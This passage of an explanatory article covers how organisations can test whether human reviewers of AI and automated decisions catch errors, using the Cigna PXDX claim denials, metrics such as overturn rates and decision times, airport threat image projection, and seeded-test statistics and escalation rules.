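That is about 100 hours of work. Six minutes per claim would have taken 30,000 hours. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PXDX cases they had cleared. One rejected claim was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, lost his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

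Patients sued Cigna in California. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some patients continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PXDX is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on these patients' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to apply for class-action status. The court had set the trial for November 2027, so it has yet to decide whether the reviews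 were adequate.

A low number of appeals would not have shown that the denials were right. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. In a follow-up on the congressional inquiry into Cigna, ProPublica gave figures for a different kind of denial, the refusal of advance approval under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five of those denials and about 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded, so roughly 16 per cent of all the denials were reversed. Nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences.

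PXDX, which applied a fixed list, was much simpler than most AI systems, but a reviewer can sign AI decisions in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action.

### Measures a small team can keep

A team of two or three can take six useful measures from its log, rota and inventory. None is reliable alone.

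| Measure | Possible warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | It falls although the cases are as hard as before | Better software also makes reviews faster |
| Share of AI outputs overturned | It falls although the system has not changed | The same share can come from careful or careless review |
| Age of the oldest waiting case | It rises week after week | Reviewers who rush keep it low, and one missing document can push it up |
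| Disagreement between reviewers who judge the same case separately | It falls to almost nothing | People with the same training can agree on the same mistake |
| Hours with nobody on duty | Any hour in which the system runs unattended | A reviewer who is on the phone counts as present |
| Share of systems with a sole reviewer | It rises | A deputy who has never practised lowers it on paper |

Very short decision times are strong evidence of poor review, because nobody can read an invoice in two seconds. Other changes in decision time are ambiguous. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who used a new display to check an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

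Faster review can let more errors through. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who checks AI drafts for as long as she believes is worthwhile. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and fixing one that gets through takes ten hours. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5 per cent of the time and she believes it makes a tenth as many errors as it does, she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft. Once the time spent fixing the extra errors is included, the organisation loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft.

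Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief. When the reviewer was given a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment involved one AI model and no people, but it illustrates why a manager should compare review times with missed errors.

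The share of outputs overturned depends on both the AI system and the reviewer:

> share overturned = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of outputs that contain an error, d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Suppose f is zero and the insurer's reviewers overturn 2 per cent of claims. They catch every error if the software is wrong in 2 per cent of claims, but only a fifth of the errors if it is wrong in 10 per cent, which lets 80 errors through in every 1,000 claims.

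Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the officers trusted a good system or had stopped judging for themselves. A high overturn rate doesn't prove that review is good either, since reviewers may be rejecting correct outputs to protect themselves.

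*Just AI Governance* recommends reading such rates together with individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. At the insurer, a colleague could judge ten approved claims a month without seeing the first verdict.

### How airports test baggage screeners

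A seeded test measures the catch rate directly, because the organisation knows where the errors are. Airports use the most established version, threat image projection. As a screener examines X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife. She presses a button if she suspects something, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. The EDPS describes the technique as a way to keep people who oversee automated systems attentive.

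In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed the responses of 728 screeners at a European airport to about 1.2 million test images over four years. The airport aimed to add a test threat to 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 test images per screener. Later, when average scores were near 90 per cent and screeners differed less, it took up to 189 images.

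They then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones. Seeded tests are therefore better for tracking changes over time than for estimating how many real errors get through.

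The gap may exist partly because some tests look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images, and 34 per cent of them showed visual flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun placed openly on a tray. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws may look for them instead of weapons.

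These results apply only partly to AI review. A screener searches a picture for familiar kinds of objects, while a caseworker has to read a file. An updated AI system may also make errors that nobody has seen before.

### Running a seeded test

The insurer could run its test as follows:

1. Someone outside the review team collects real errors from complaints, appeals and past corrections, and turns each into a new claim with different names and dates.
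2. She writes down the correct decision for each claim and what will count as a catch.
3. The software puts these claims into the ordinary queue at random times, in the same format as the others and on every shift.
4. A separate block prevents a seeded claim from triggering a payment or letter, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. The reviewer learns the result as soon as she has decided. The log records it, along with the number of claims she had already reviewed that day.
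6. The organiser replaces claims that reviewers have seen, and counts how often they reject correct claims, since someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

The collection should include missing information as well as wrong information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but a test with only wrong figures could not show whether they overlook a missing invoice.

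An error should count as caught only if the reviewer stops the wrong decision. An insurance reviewer who notes that an invoice looks odd but still approves the payment has not done so. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They said they disagreed with 44 per cent of planted errors and 10 per cent of correct ratings. But they revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, compared with 17 per cent after seeing a correct AI rating.

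### What 16 out of 20 means

Suppose the council plants two false accusations a week among the benefit fraud alerts that Osei, its data analyst, reviews. After ten weeks she has caught 16 of 20, or 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 94 per cent. If her true catch rate were 56 per cent, she would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of catching 16 or more, and if it were 94 per cent, she would have the same chance of catching 16 or fewer. The council therefore can't tell whether she misses almost half of the errors or very few.

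| Known errors caught | 95% confidence interval | Time needed at two a week |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% | 10 weeks |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% | 25 weeks |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 50 weeks |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 100 weeks |

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, as it also does in random checks of low-risk decisions. If Osei caught all 20 errors, the council could be 95 per cent confident only that her miss rate is below about 14 per cent.

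A small team therefore has to pool its results over months. The insurer's three reviewers, with two tests each per week, would reach 100 tests in about 17 weeks. However, a pooled average can hide a weak reviewer. If two reviewers catch 95 per cent of errors and the third catches 50 per cent, the team still averages 80 per cent. The insurer should also keep results from before and after a software update separate, because they are for two different systems.

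A warning rule lets the council act before it has a precise estimate of Osei's catch rate. The council could investigate whenever she misses five or more of 20 planted errors, so a score of 16 would not trigger an investigation. If she catches 90 per cent of errors, this rule would give a false alarm in about 4 per cent of rounds. If her catch rate had fallen to 70 per cent, the rule would detect the fall about 76 per cent of the time. If it had fallen to 60 per cent, the rule would detect it about 95 per cent of the time.

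The catch rate also helps to interpret the overturn rate. Suppose the insurer's reviewers correctly overturn 8 per cent of their 112 daily claims:

> share of claims with an error = share correctly overturned ÷ catch rate

If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, then 10 per cent of claims contain an error and reviewers miss about two a day. If the 80 per cent came from only 20 tests, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from one every two days to seven a day. The airport results suggest that real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones, in which case reviewers would miss more.

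### Extra work, suspicion and surveillance

Each of the insurer's reviewers spends only 12 minutes a week on two seeded claims, but preparing six new claims a week, at half an hour each, would take someone else three hours. A sole reviewer cannot plant errors for herself, so her employer may have to ask another department or a partner organisation to do it.

Reviewers who know about the tests may work more carefully, as the airport's screeners may have done. That is partly the purpose, because extra threats counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. But reviewers may become careful only with claims that look like tests. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the software says it contains no projection, and they recommend keeping covert tests as well. At the insurer, a colleague could run a covert test by submitting an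 invented claim through the public website, which would test the AI system and the reviewer together.

The objection to surveillance is harder to answer because managers could use the test results against staff, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The insurer should tell reviewers that it runs seeded tests, but not when, and should keep individual results out of appraisals.

Statistics support that restriction. When a test has consequences for an individual, psychologists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. At the airport, reaching that level took an average of 214 test images per screener. With 20 images, the reliability would be only about 0.3, so most of the differences between people would be due to chance. EU rules require screeners with low scores to retrain and pass a test before they resume work, but each screener at this airport saw an average of 345 test images every six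 months, more than the 214 needed. An insurance reviewer who gets two test cases a week would need about two years to reach 214.

### What to do after a bad result

The organiser should first check that the planted errors were clear and that the software displayed them properly. If the test was sound, the insurer should lower the volume of claims, because it can do this the same day. If two reviewers have 56 claims each, cutting the AI system's output by a third leaves them with 37 each. The insurer can then plant two errors a day for each reviewer and have 20 new results within a week. A clear improvement would suggest that overload caused the misses.

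If the catch rate stays low, the next step is to limit what the AI system may do. Suppose the reviewers missed six of eight errors in hospital claims but one of 12 in other claims. The insurer could stop the system from deciding hospital claims and have its claims staff settle them by hand until the reviewers have retrained.

Adding people comes third because recruiting and training take months. Hiring works best if the catch rate recovered when the volume was lowered, since the team can then raise the volume again with more reviewers. If the catch rate didn't recover, new reviewers with the same training would probably miss the same errors. The restrictions should stay in place until the new reviewers have passed a seeded test.

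The insurer should suspend the system if the catch rate stays below the agreed minimum or if the insurer cannot take the earlier steps. If a missed error could kill someone or cause other irreversible harm, the organisation should suspend the system first and can work through the other steps while it is off.

None of this corrects the errors that reviewers have already missed. If 11 claims a day contain an error and reviewers catch only 60 per cent, they miss about 220 in ten weeks. The insurer should recheck decisions made since the last good test result, starting with the largest payments and the refusals.

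### Who makes the decision

These steps cost money and delay work, so the person responsible for the AI system's output has a reason to put them off. At the council, only the head of HR can stop the job-screening software. Suppose she also bought it, relies on it to fill vacancies on time, and manages Osei's work on it. Osei would have to report bad test results to her, and she would then decide whether to suspend a product she chose.

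The council should give the decision to someone outside HR, such as the head of internal audit. That person should receive the test results at the same time as the head of HR, can order any of the steps, and has to agree before the software restarts. The head of HR can appeal to the chief executive, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal. A small company without an auditor could give this role to a director whose pay and targets don't depend on the product.

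Osei should still be able to pause the software herself when she sees a serious error, without waiting for a test result or the auditor. The council should agree in writing on the minimum catch rate and the response to a bad result before the first test, when nobody knows whose product will fail it.
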